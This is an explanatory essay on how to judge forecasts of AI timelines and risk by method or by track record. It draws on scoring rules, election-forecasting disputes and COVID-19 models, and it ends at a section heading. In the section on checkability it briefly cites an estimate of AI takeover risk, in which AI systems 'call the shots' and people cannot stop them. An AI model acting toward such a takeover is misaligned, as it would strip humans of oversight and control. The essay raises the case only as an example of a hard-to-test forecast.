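# Method or Track Record: How to Judge Forecasts of AI Timelines and AI Risk

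## What does it mean to trust a forecast for its method or for its record?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict when AI systems will reach certain abilities and how much harm they might do. Governments, companies and grant-makers use them to plan laws, budgets and emergency measures. Most of these planners cannot produce their own forecasts, so they have to decide whose to believe. A forecaster's track record, meaning earlier forecasts scored against what happened, can help them decide. So can methodological transparency, which lets outsiders see and check the data, assumptions and reasoning, and re-run the forecast.

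It is hard to decide which forecast to trust when one forecaster has only a published method and the other has only a track record. Suppose a modeller whose forecasts have never been scored publishes a spreadsheet of computing trends and uses it to tell a minister that there is a 40 percent chance of human-level AI within five years. A tournament forecaster with years of excellent results on elections and wars tells the minister the chance is 5 percent and gives no reasons. The minister can read the spreadsheet but cannot tell whether its assumptions hold. The tournament results are real, but they concern other subjects.

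In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It brought together domain experts, who have professional knowledge of a subject, and superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions months ahead. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described them as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

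### How soon anyone can check

Forecasters can build a track record only as their questions resolve, meaning that the answers are known and anyone can score the forecasts. AI questions differ greatly in how long this takes, and those about capability milestones resolve fastest. Participants in the XPT forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent probability and domain experts 8.6 percent.

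Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive take longer to check, and someone has to judge whether it has arrived. One XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. Naming a judge gives a question about a vague concept a definite answer, but it means participants are also forecasting Bostrom's opinion.

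Probabilities of catastrophe are much harder to test. In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless (lecture quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Suppose a critic says 0.1 percent, and a listener starts out thinking the two equally likely to be right. A year without a takeover has a probability of 0.9 if Christiano is right and 0.999 if the critic is, so after such a year the listener should still think Christiano has about a 47 percent chance of being right. A takeover would settle the dispute, but people would probably no longer be able to use the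 result.

Christiano's three-year figure is also conditional. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives it as an estimate for the case where AI labs fail to take proactive steps. If three years pass without an AI takeover and the labs have taken some steps, there may be nothing to score, and people can argue about whether the labs did enough.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In practice, anyone who wants to judge forecasts of catastrophe by track record has to use the forecasters' record on AI milestones or geopolitics instead.

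### Scoring a record

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The most common is the Brier score, proposed in 1950. It is (*p* − *y*)² averaged over questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

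Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each predicted whether five new AI results would appear within a year, and only one did. The last column shows the forecasts of a mechanical rule that assumes little will change and gives every event a 10 percent chance.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | did not happen | 5% | 40% | 10% |
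| 3 | did not happen | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | did not happen | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | did not happen | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| Average logarithmic score | | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Ana beats Ben on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score because of question 5, where Ana was confident and wrong. The Brier penalty for a single question is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If Ana had said 99 percent instead of 95, the average Brier score would have risen only to 0.201, but the logarithmic score would have jumped to 0.98. At 100 percent, the logarithmic score would have been infinite.

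*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule has to decide which errors matter. Someone who worries about a forecaster dismissing a disaster with near-certainty has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. The forecasting site Metaculus uses it, while Good Judgment Open uses Brier. Published Brier scores also use two scales. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses the one that doubles the score, so a 50 percent forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

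Statisticians call both rules proper, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating an honest belief. Under the Brier score, if Ana believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, Ana's expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Scoring by plain distance instead of squared distance would not be proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also argue that proper rules encourage careful and honest forecasts.

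Calibration is one part of a good score. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Ana gave at least 90 percent to two events and only one happened, which looks like overconfidence, though two events are hardly enough to show it. A calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. Someone who had said 20 percent to all five questions would have matched the frequency exactly and earned a Brier score of 0.160, better than anyone in the table. But those forecasts would have lacked what forecasting researchers call discrimination, because they gave no hint about which event to prepare for.

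### Why a score needs a baseline

Ana and Ben both look skilled compared with a coin-flipper who always says 50 percent and scores 0.25, but neither does compared with the "no change" rule, on either score. Real forecasters have had similar results. When 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts had far outscored a sample of the educated public. As individuals, though, they failed to beat a "no change" algorithm or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the "no change" algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

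The questions are part of the explanation. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a mechanical rule does well on such questions. If four of the five events in the table had happened, the "no change" column would have had a poor Brier score of 0.65. The baseline's score therefore indicates how much skill the questions required. A forecaster who scores worse than "no change" over a quiet period may still be the better guide to an upheaval, but the score cannot show this.

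Where a betting market exists, its price makes a tougher baseline. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that scores AI systems and people, gives entrants the market price for some questions. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's August standings, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters who did worse than they would have by copying that price. None of the 527 on the leaderboard demonstrably beat it after the analysis corrected for testing so many forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a milder correction for comparing people who answered different questions. It subtracts the average score on each question from the forecaster's score and divides the result by the spread of scores. This adjusts for question difficulty, but it measures a forecaster only against the others, who may all be poor.

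### What counts as a comparable case

The 10 percent in the "no change" column presumably came from how often such events had happened in comparable years. A set of past cases treated as comparable is called a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a standard example about gatecrashers at a rodeo. One attendee, Alfred, is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent judging by all attendees, 10 percent judging by former boy scouts, and 33 percent judging by Canadians. There are no data on other Canadian former boy scouts.

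Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probability as personal judgment rather than frequency does not avoid the problem, and that the other main interpretations of probability face their own versions of it. Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution for people who make many predictions. If two hospital models often disagree about which patients will return, analysts can check what happened to the patients on whom they disagree. At least one model will prove wrong about that group and can be improved. Human-level AI can arrive only once, so there is no such group of outcomes to show whether a forecaster should compare it with earlier general-purpose inventions or with the recent pace of AI benchmarks.

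Relying on a track record requires the same kind of choice. To trust the tournament forecaster on AI, the minister must assume that questions about elections and wars are comparable to questions about machines that do not exist yet, and the record itself cannot establish that they are.

### Degrees of transparency

Method has its own gradations. A forecaster can go as far as any of these steps:

1. State a conclusion, such as "30 percent by 2035". Outsiders can disagree with it but have nothing to examine.
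2. Give reasons, so that readers can look for gaps and ask what would change the forecaster's mind.
3. Publish the inputs: the data, the assumed growth rates, the expert estimates. Readers can then dispute a particular number.
4. Release a model that others can re-run, which shows how far the answer moves when an assumption does.
5. Register the forecast before the event, with a date and clear terms for resolving it.

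Unlike the rest, registration doesn't show a forecaster's reasoning, since a forecaster can register a number alone. It prevents forecasters from quietly changing their forecasts later, so those forecasts can be used to build a track record.

*Reproducible Research in Computational Science* (Peng, 2011) describes a similar scale for scientific papers. It runs from publication alone, through code, then code and data, to a linked package that anyone can execute, and ends with full replication, in which independent investigators collect new data. Peng also warned that a reproducible analysis may still be wrong. This warning applies strongly to AI timelines, because a thousand people can run the same model and get the same date from the same mistaken assumption, although being able to run the model gives them a way to find that assumption.

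Much of the reasoning behind an AI forecast is never entered in a spreadsheet, and the most useful guidance for this part is about how to explain it in writing. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, starts from the reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" His main advice to writers is to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, indicate which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. That support might be careful study of the evidence, a skim of it, or a vague impression from conversations. He also advises writers to say so when their reasons are too diffuse to share.

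One of Muehlhauser's examples is Open Philanthropy's own statement that transformative AI within 20 years had a probability of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Another comes from his report on which animals are conscious, which included a table of species and factors that a reader could easily take for the source of his probabilities. He told readers that he had reached the probabilities by intuition first and filled in the table afterwards. An AI forecaster can build a model around a hunch in the same way, and only a candid account of the process would reveal it. Muehlhauser does not suggest that candour makes a forecast accurate. It tells readers what the writer is claiming and why, but not whether the probabilities are any good.

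### Goldman's layperson

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes the minister's predicament in general terms. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field worth relying on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

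An expert's argument seldom gives a novice direct justification for believing its conclusion. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot know whether they are true, and the novice is no better placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. The argument can still provide indirect justification. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more, even without following the technical detail. Goldman treats this inference as delicate because polished debaters can give the same impression.

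Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false, hearing the expert endorse it should double a novice's odds that it is true. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view separately doubles them again. Followers who would have agreed with the first expert whether or not the claim was true add nothing, however many there are. The same is partly true of AI forecasters who all rely on one published trend. Bias is often easier to detect than this kind of dependence. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

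Goldman writes that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", because a statement that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there can look up on the day. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such things right can infer that the person is an expert without having that expertise. Goldman adds that luck is an unlikely explanation when there are innumerable possible answers, as in choosing the right drug among thousands or the steps that land a spacecraft on the moon.

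Track records are harder to rely on for forecasts about AI. Everyone can eventually see whether a milestone has been reached, but we may never be able to check a probability of catastrophe while it is still useful. Most forecasting questions also have yes-or-no answers, so guesses are right fairly often.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find the records they need; a juror, for example, cannot collect them during a trial. He proposes that verified experts vouch for others by training them or assessing their work. For AI, this would mean asking forecasters who have done well on resolved milestones to examine the modeller's spreadsheet, which they could do only if the modeller had published it.

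## How many elections does it take to tell skill from luck?

US presidential elections have much of what is needed to judge forecasters by their records. The question is clear, the answer comes on a known date, and several forecasters publish probabilities beforehand. But there is only one election every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one by their records.

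They first compared a forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin. They assumed that the forecaster always has the same chance of being right, that the pundit guesses independently, and that each election is independent of the last. These assumptions are deliberately generous, so that each result provides as much evidence of skill as possible. The table shows how many elections are needed for the forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

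| Forecaster's chance of calling the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Nate Silver founded, correctly called three of the four elections from 2008 to 2020, so the 75 percent row fits its record. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5 percent chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5 percent chance of being behind, and a 50 percent chance of being level.

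Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. Suppose the favourite in each election has an 89 percent chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. An ideal forecaster says 89 percent each time and a rival says 85. Under the Brier score, the forecaster whose probability is closer to the rate at which favourites won leads, so the ideal forecaster leads only if that rate is above 87 percent. Over 20 elections, luck typically moves the rate by about seven points in either direction, more than the four points between the two forecasts. Grimmer and colleagues found that the ideal forecaster would need 2,588 years to have a 95 percent chance of leading. It would take a century against a rival who always says 70 percent, and 28 years against one who always says 50 percent.

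They report the same waiting times for average absolute error, but the formulas in their appendix don't support this. Absolute error is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and scoring by it rewards overconfidence. The ideal forecaster would therefore probably overtake the 85 percent rival within a few elections, and a forecaster who always said 100 percent would overtake both.

### Why 51 contests are not 51 tests

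A presidential election is also 51 separate contests, one in each state and one in the District of Columbia. But the polls tend to be wrong in many states at once, and then so are the forecasts. A single election therefore provides less evidence of a forecaster's skill than 51 independent tests would.

Let *N* be the number of contests in one election, σ² the variance of a single hit-or-miss result, and *r* the correlation between any two contests in whether the forecaster gets them right. The variance of the forecaster's hit rate combines *N* variances of σ² with *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², all divided by *N*². That comes to σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*. Over *T* elections, Grimmer and colleagues write it as

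σ²(1 − *r*)/(*NT*) + σ²*r*/*T*

Adding more contests shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Only more elections can reduce that one.

If the contests were independent, the variance for one election would be σ²/*N*. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of tests in an election, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). With 51 contests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 51/26, or about 2, so ten elections would supply about 20 tests instead of 510. Forecasting every county wouldn't help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, and Grimmer and colleagues expect the correlation between counties to be even higher. Nobody knows the value of *r*, but even at 0.1 the 51 contests would amount to only 8.5 tests. The same arithmetic applies to AI questions whose answers depend on one shared trend.

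The formula also treats every contest as equally hard to predict, although some, such as Wyoming's, are easy. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, add that a small number of tests reveals little even when the tests are independent. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70 percent chance, good calibration is consistent with anywhere from about five to nine of them happening.

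Grimmer and colleagues then replaced the single correlation with a more realistic simulation. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew sequences of 1,000 elections from it, which made the model's own forecast perfect by construction. The table shows how long it would take to tell the perfect forecast from four rivals. One column scores the forecasts on their probabilities for each state, and the other on their error in electoral votes, which the states award and which decide the presidency.

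| Rival forecast | Years needed, by state Brier score | Years needed, by error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, reused | 56 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | more than 4,000 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 88 | 176 |

The waits are shorter with state scores, but a forecaster can score better on average across the states and still be worse at picking the president, because a few large, close states decide the result. These waits are also probably too short. There are good reasons to think that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model made the states too independent of one another, and if it did, each simulated election contains more information than a real one.

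A record this short can't show even whether polls or "fundamentals", such as economic growth, predict elections better. Poll-based forecasts are often updated until the day before the vote, while fundamentals forecasts are usually made weeks or months ahead. In 2008 and 2012, the poll-based forecasts that Grimmer and colleagues list missed the two-party vote share by about 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.7 for fundamentals. In 2016 and 2020, the poll-based forecasts missed by 1.2 points and fundamentals by 0.3. Over all four elections, the average errors were 0.9 for polls and 1.0 for fundamentals. The comparison slightly favors fundamentals, because each year's fundamentals figure is the error of an average of at least ten forecasts, whose individual mistakes partly cancel. The poll-based forecasts are not averaged in this way.

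### What readers of the models could see

Before the 2016 election, published estimates of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning ran from 71 percent to over 99 percent, according to Kennedy, Saad and colleagues (2018). Drew Linzer noted on Votamatic that the best guess of every poll-based model had Clinton winning the same states and 323 electoral votes. The forecasters differed over how far the polls might all be off in the same direction.

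Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium was at the top of the range, at over 99 percent according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016). In a Consortium post that December, Wang wrote that he had assumed a shared polling error of less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. He later explained, also for the Consortium, that a single line of code set the assumed error. His election-eve calculation used a 1.1-point lead and gave Clinton a 93 percent chance, but with a shared error of two points it would have given 68 percent. In a rough check using a bell curve, a 1.1-point lead similarly gives a 93 percent chance of winning if the typical error is 0.75 points, and about 71 percent if it is 2.

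Silver had pointed out this weakness before the 2016 failure, writing that Wang's model "substantially underestimates the uncertainty associated with polling averages" (quoted by Good Authority, a political science site). He didn't need to wait for Wang to be wrong, because the size of past polling errors was on record.

Natalie Jackson's forecast for the Huffington Post reached a 98 percent chance of a Clinton win in a different way. Jackson wrote in an article for the Center for Politics that she had chosen not to add sources of error she considered subjective. Her main allowance for uncertainty depended on the number of days left, so it shrank as the election approached. Clinton's chances therefore rose from 84 percent in early October, even as some polls tightened. Jackson concluded that a forecaster who insists on a purely data-driven model "will underestimate error".

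Errors shared across states make an upset in several of them more likely. Chance's *Epic Fail?* discusses this correlation using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, which gave Donald Trump a 23 percent chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 16.5 percent chance of winning Wisconsin. If the two results were independent, he would have had only a 3.8 percent chance of winning both. If he could win Wisconsin only when he also won Pennsylvania, that chance would have been 16.5 percent. A forecaster who treats the states as nearly independent will therefore give almost no chance to an upset that requires winning several of them.

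The 2016 result was also stronger evidence than the long waiting times might suggest. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on election morning FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 72 percent chance of winning and the New York Times gave her 91 percent. Trump's win was 14 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Jackson's, but only about three times as likely as under the Times's. One surprise can be strong evidence against a forecaster who was nearly certain and still leave more cautious forecasters hard to rank.

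### The 2020 audit

In 2020 the statistician Andrew Gelman was helping The Economist with its election model, and he thought FiveThirtyEight's had some odd features. FiveThirtyEight kept its code secret, but a reader of Gelman's blog noticed that it had posted a file of 40,000 simulated elections with state-by-state results. Gelman's *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) describes what he found in the file.

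New Jersey was safely Democratic and Alaska leaned heavily Republican. Trump won Alaska in 80 percent of the simulations where he lost New Jersey, but in only 58 percent of those where he won it. A Republican win in New Jersey would surely mean that the polls had missed a national swing, so Trump's chances in Alaska should have gone up. The correlation between his vote shares in Washington and Mississippi was even stranger, at −0.42.

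Gelman suspected that these links also explained why the model gave long shots, such as Biden winning Alabama, a chance of about 2 percent. If states vary too independently, their errors cancel in the national total. A modeller who wants a sensible amount of national uncertainty then has to make each state's range too wide.

Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that critics should read the published methodology. He called the objections "more debatable than wrong". Gelman answered that he had tried to read the methodology but found it hard to follow, and that he could test his suspicions only once he had the simulations. Some of Gelman's commenters sided with Silver, arguing that an upset as large as a Trump win in New Jersey might well have a local cause. The scenario had only about a 1 percent chance, so the model could be badly wrong about it with little effect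 on the headline forecast.

The Economist's model had faults too. Early in the campaign, it gave Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote, according to Gelman and colleagues. The team thought this was too high and found bugs in the model, as well as correlations between states that were too low. Fixing these problems lowered the figure only to 98 percent. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports that when the team fitted its model to the previous three elections, nearly 10 percent of state results fell outside ranges that should have contained 95 percent of them.

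The Economist's final forecast gave Biden a 96 percent chance of winning, a figure that *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020) examined on the eve of the vote. Biden won, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.002, better than the 0.012 for FiveThirtyEight, which had given him 89 percent. But in *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman judged that his team's Economist forecast had been overconfident and that FiveThirtyEight's had not. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that The Economist had the better forecast.

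### Forecasts that swing too much

Readers can also test a forecast before the result is known. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next week ought to raise it today, so nobody should be able to predict which way an honest forecast will move. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Polls, by contrast, can move predictably. Michael Dukakis led the polls in the summer of 1988, but Gelman and colleagues think a well-informed forecaster would have expected a shift towards George H. W. Bush and allowed for it in July.

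The rule limits how often a forecast can swing wildly. Suppose many candidates are each given a 90 percent chance of winning, and a share *s* of them later drop to 10 percent. If the probabilities are right, 10 percent of the candidates who drop will win, and at most all of the others will. For 90 percent of all the candidates to win, 0.1*s* + (1 − *s*) must be at least 0.9, so *s* can be no more than one in nine. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) uses the same drop as its example and warns that a procedure that regularly produces such swings has problems.

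Gelman and colleagues did not expect either 2020 model to satisfy the rule. The Economist's model, for example, used current economic conditions without modelling how they might change by November. A forecaster with no skill could also easily pass the test by saying 60 percent every day until the election, since that forecast never swings.

Grimmer and colleagues doubt that examining methods helps much in ranking serious forecasters. Criteria such as transparency and reproducibility, they write, help to rule out psychics and "prescient barn animals". But when forecasts are all plausible, one analyst may call another's reasoning ad hoc, and they can't settle the dispute without results. The argument over New Jersey and Alaska supports this view, because no one has ever seen the event they disagree about. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman say much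 the same about their own belief that The Economist's model was better, since nobody can run the election 40,000 times to check.

But their remark understates what happened in 2016. Wang was a serious forecaster with a good reputation, but Silver identified the faulty assumption before the election. He could do so because that assumption had its own track record in decades of polls and results. Inspection seems to work well when a critic can check a component of the model against separate data, and much less well when the component is a judgment about something unprecedented.

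### Is 95 percent the right bar?

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, accepted most of the case against the forecasters but objected to counting only wins and losses, because forecasters also predict margins. Anyone who gave each candidate a 50% chance in the landslides of 1984 and 1996 would have looked ridiculous, yet a count of correct calls gives full credit to someone who guessed both winners by flipping a coin.

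Suppose two forecasters make independent, bell-shaped errors in predicting the vote share, and one's errors are typically twice as large as the other's. By a rough calculation, the better forecaster needs only about seven elections to have a 95 percent chance of having the lower average squared error. If the worse forecaster's errors are just 10 percent larger, it takes about 300 elections, or 1,200 years. Margins are therefore enough to identify a bad forecaster within a career, but not to rank two good ones. Gelman agreed that forecasting accuracy alone can't decide between reasonable forecasts.

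Grimmer and colleagues replied that a more sensible opponent would be harder to beat than the coin-flipper. A pundit who reads the polls or repeats a published forecast can do about as well as the forecaster. G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested a baseline that starts from how each state voted last time, and said he would be more troubled if a forecast lost to that.

Gelman also gave a practical reason to keep forecasting. Journalists, campaigns and gamblers will combine the polls into some kind of forecast anyway, and he would rather someone did it well. Grimmer and colleagues accepted poll averaging, but argued that it doesn't justify adding probabilities that nobody can test.

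In *Election predictions can’t be proven*, the mathematician Jay Daigle (2024) agreed that a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time would need almost a century to pass a conventional statistical test, but he rejected that standard for judging forecasts. He argued that scientists require strong evidence because other researchers build on their results, but most decisions can't wait for that much certainty. Investors who waited until they knew which companies would succeed would be too late to invest. Meanwhile, people can look at a forecaster's record in congressional elections and criticise the model's assumptions.

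Daigle is right that weak evidence still counts, but four elections provide little of it. Suppose someone initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled enough to call 75 percent of elections correctly or to be flipping coins, and then sees three correct calls out of four. That record is about 1.7 times as likely from the skilled forecaster, so the probability of skill should rise from 50 to 63 percent. This might be enough to choose between two free websites, but hardly enough to justify risking much. Grimmer and colleagues also doubt that the congressional record would add much, because presidential elections pose distinct problems and a model that does well elsewhere may not do well on them.

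### The 2024 and 2026 elections

The 2024 presidential election added almost nothing to the forecasters' records. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends Silver's final forecast, which was exactly 50-50 and so would get a coin-flipper's Brier score of 0.25 whoever won. The pattern of state results was more informative. Trump won all seven swing states, and if these had been independent coin flips, one candidate or the other would have swept them only once in 64 elections. In *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map*, Silver pointed out that this was the most common map in his simulations, which allowed for polling errors shared across states.

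It was also becoming unclear which forecaster each record belonged to. By 2024 Silver had left FiveThirtyEight and was criticising its new model. *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) discusses that dispute, which began in July, when the new model had the race even and The Economist gave the Republicans about a 75 percent chance. FiveThirtyEight has since closed, and Rakich (2026), in *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*, found more forecasting sites than ever. Silver now publishes as Silver Bulletin, and Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, which covered its first election in 2026. Anyone relying on FiveThirtyEight's three correct calls out of four would have to decide whether to credit them to Silver, to his old model or to no one.

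In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, ranked the forecasters by Brier score the same week. FiftyPlusOne had given the Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House and came first, while Decision Desk HQ, at 84 percent, came last. Because the ranking scores a single outcome, it only lists the forecasters by the probability they gave the Democrats. The top forecaster's probability was less than 1.2 times the bottom one's, and Morris acknowledged that very small modelling differences could have put any of the others first.

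Morris also reported that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of who would control Congress beat those of Kalshi, a prediction market, on all 95 days from 1 August. But all 95 comparisons depended on the same two results. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did almost throughout, so once the Democrats won, its forecasts were bound to score better on nearly every day.

Individual races offer more tests, but the forecasters' ranking depended on the measure. Silver Bulletin came first overall on Morris's six measures. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the Times ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole campaign, although prediction markets did better on individual races in the final days.

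The races were also far from independent. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the next day that the final polling average had the Democrats ahead by 8.9 points in the national House vote, which they were on course to win by about 13. They also won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) checked five pollsters in those races and found that every miss of more than five points had understated the Democrats. The party won 56 Senate seats. On election morning, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) had quoted Morris's estimate that it would win 54 if the polls erred as they had in the last two midterms, and 50 if they erred as in recent presidential years.

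Pollsters had underestimated Trump in three presidential elections in a row, and many had adjusted their samples to avoid missing Republicans again. Morris warned in September that these adjustments might lead them to underestimate the Democrats. The polls did underestimate the Democrats, but *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) attributes most of the error to pollsters who had representative samples of the public but guessed wrongly about who would vote.

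## What did pandemic models show about open methods and scored forecasts?

Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths got a new result every week, while election forecasters wait years for each one. There were also far more COVID-19 forecasters. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports 110 models in a single American archive by May 2022. The pandemic offers evidence about method as well as track record, because it also set off a public argument about a famous model whose code nobody outside the team could read.

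### Two ways to model an epidemic

A mechanistic model simulates how infection passes from person to person. Its most important input is usually the reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London chose 2.4 as their main estimate, with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. If that interval never varies, infections multiply about 57-fold in 30 days with an R₀ of 2.4, and more than 320-fold with an R₀ of 3.5.

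Growth slows as people become immune. Let *z* be the share of the population that eventually catches the virus. In the simplest model, each person is exposed R₀*z* times on average, so the chance of escaping every exposure is e^(−R₀*z*). That chance must equal 1 − *z*, the share who never catch the virus, so for an R₀ of 2.4, *z* is about 88 percent. Imperial's simulation, in which people mix mainly in households, schools and workplaces, gave 81 percent.

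A curve-fitting model leaves out infection altogether. The modeller chooses a family of curves that deaths have followed elsewhere and finds the one that best matches the deaths so far. The best-known example came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, give its formula for cumulative deaths by day *t*:

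D(*t*) = (*p*/2)[1 + erf(*α*(*t* − *β*))]

Here *p* is the final death toll, *β* is the day daily deaths peak, *α* sets how steeply they rise, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Under this formula, daily deaths form a symmetrical bell curve. On the peak day erf is zero, so D equals *p*/2, and half of all deaths have happened by then. A modeller who got the peak right would still underestimate the total wherever deaths fell more slowly than they had risen.

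IHME's team worked this way because they thought mechanistic modellers would have to borrow too many assumptions from other viruses. They also pointed out that deaths in Wuhan had peaked long before everyone was infected. But Wuhan had been under a strict lockdown, so its curve was a good guide only to places that would impose a similar one.

### Forecasts and scenarios

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, separates forecasts from what he calls conditional projections. A forecast tries to predict what will happen, so it must include a guess about what governments will do. A conditional projection predicts what would happen under a stated policy, whether or not anyone is likely to adopt it. A hospital administrator buying ventilators needs a forecast, but a governor deciding whether to close businesses needs a projection for each option, because a forecast already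 includes a guess about the governor's decision.

A modeller can turn projections into a forecast by weighting each one by the probability that its policy will be adopted. For example, if a modeller projects 60,000 deaths with strict distancing and 160,000 without it, and gives strict distancing a 20 percent chance, the forecast is 0.2 × 60,000 + 0.8 × 160,000, or 140,000 deaths. If the government does not impose strict distancing and 150,000 people die, the 160,000 projection looks accurate, but the outcome does not show whether the 60,000 projection was right.

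Scoring is harder still when people act on a projection. If a warning of 500,000 deaths persuades a government to intervene, we would expect a much lower death toll whether the warning was accurate or far too high. Comparing the warning with the actual toll would penalise the modeller for being heeded. The fair comparison is between the actual toll and the modeller's projection, if there is one, for the policy the government adopted.

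### Imperial's Report 9

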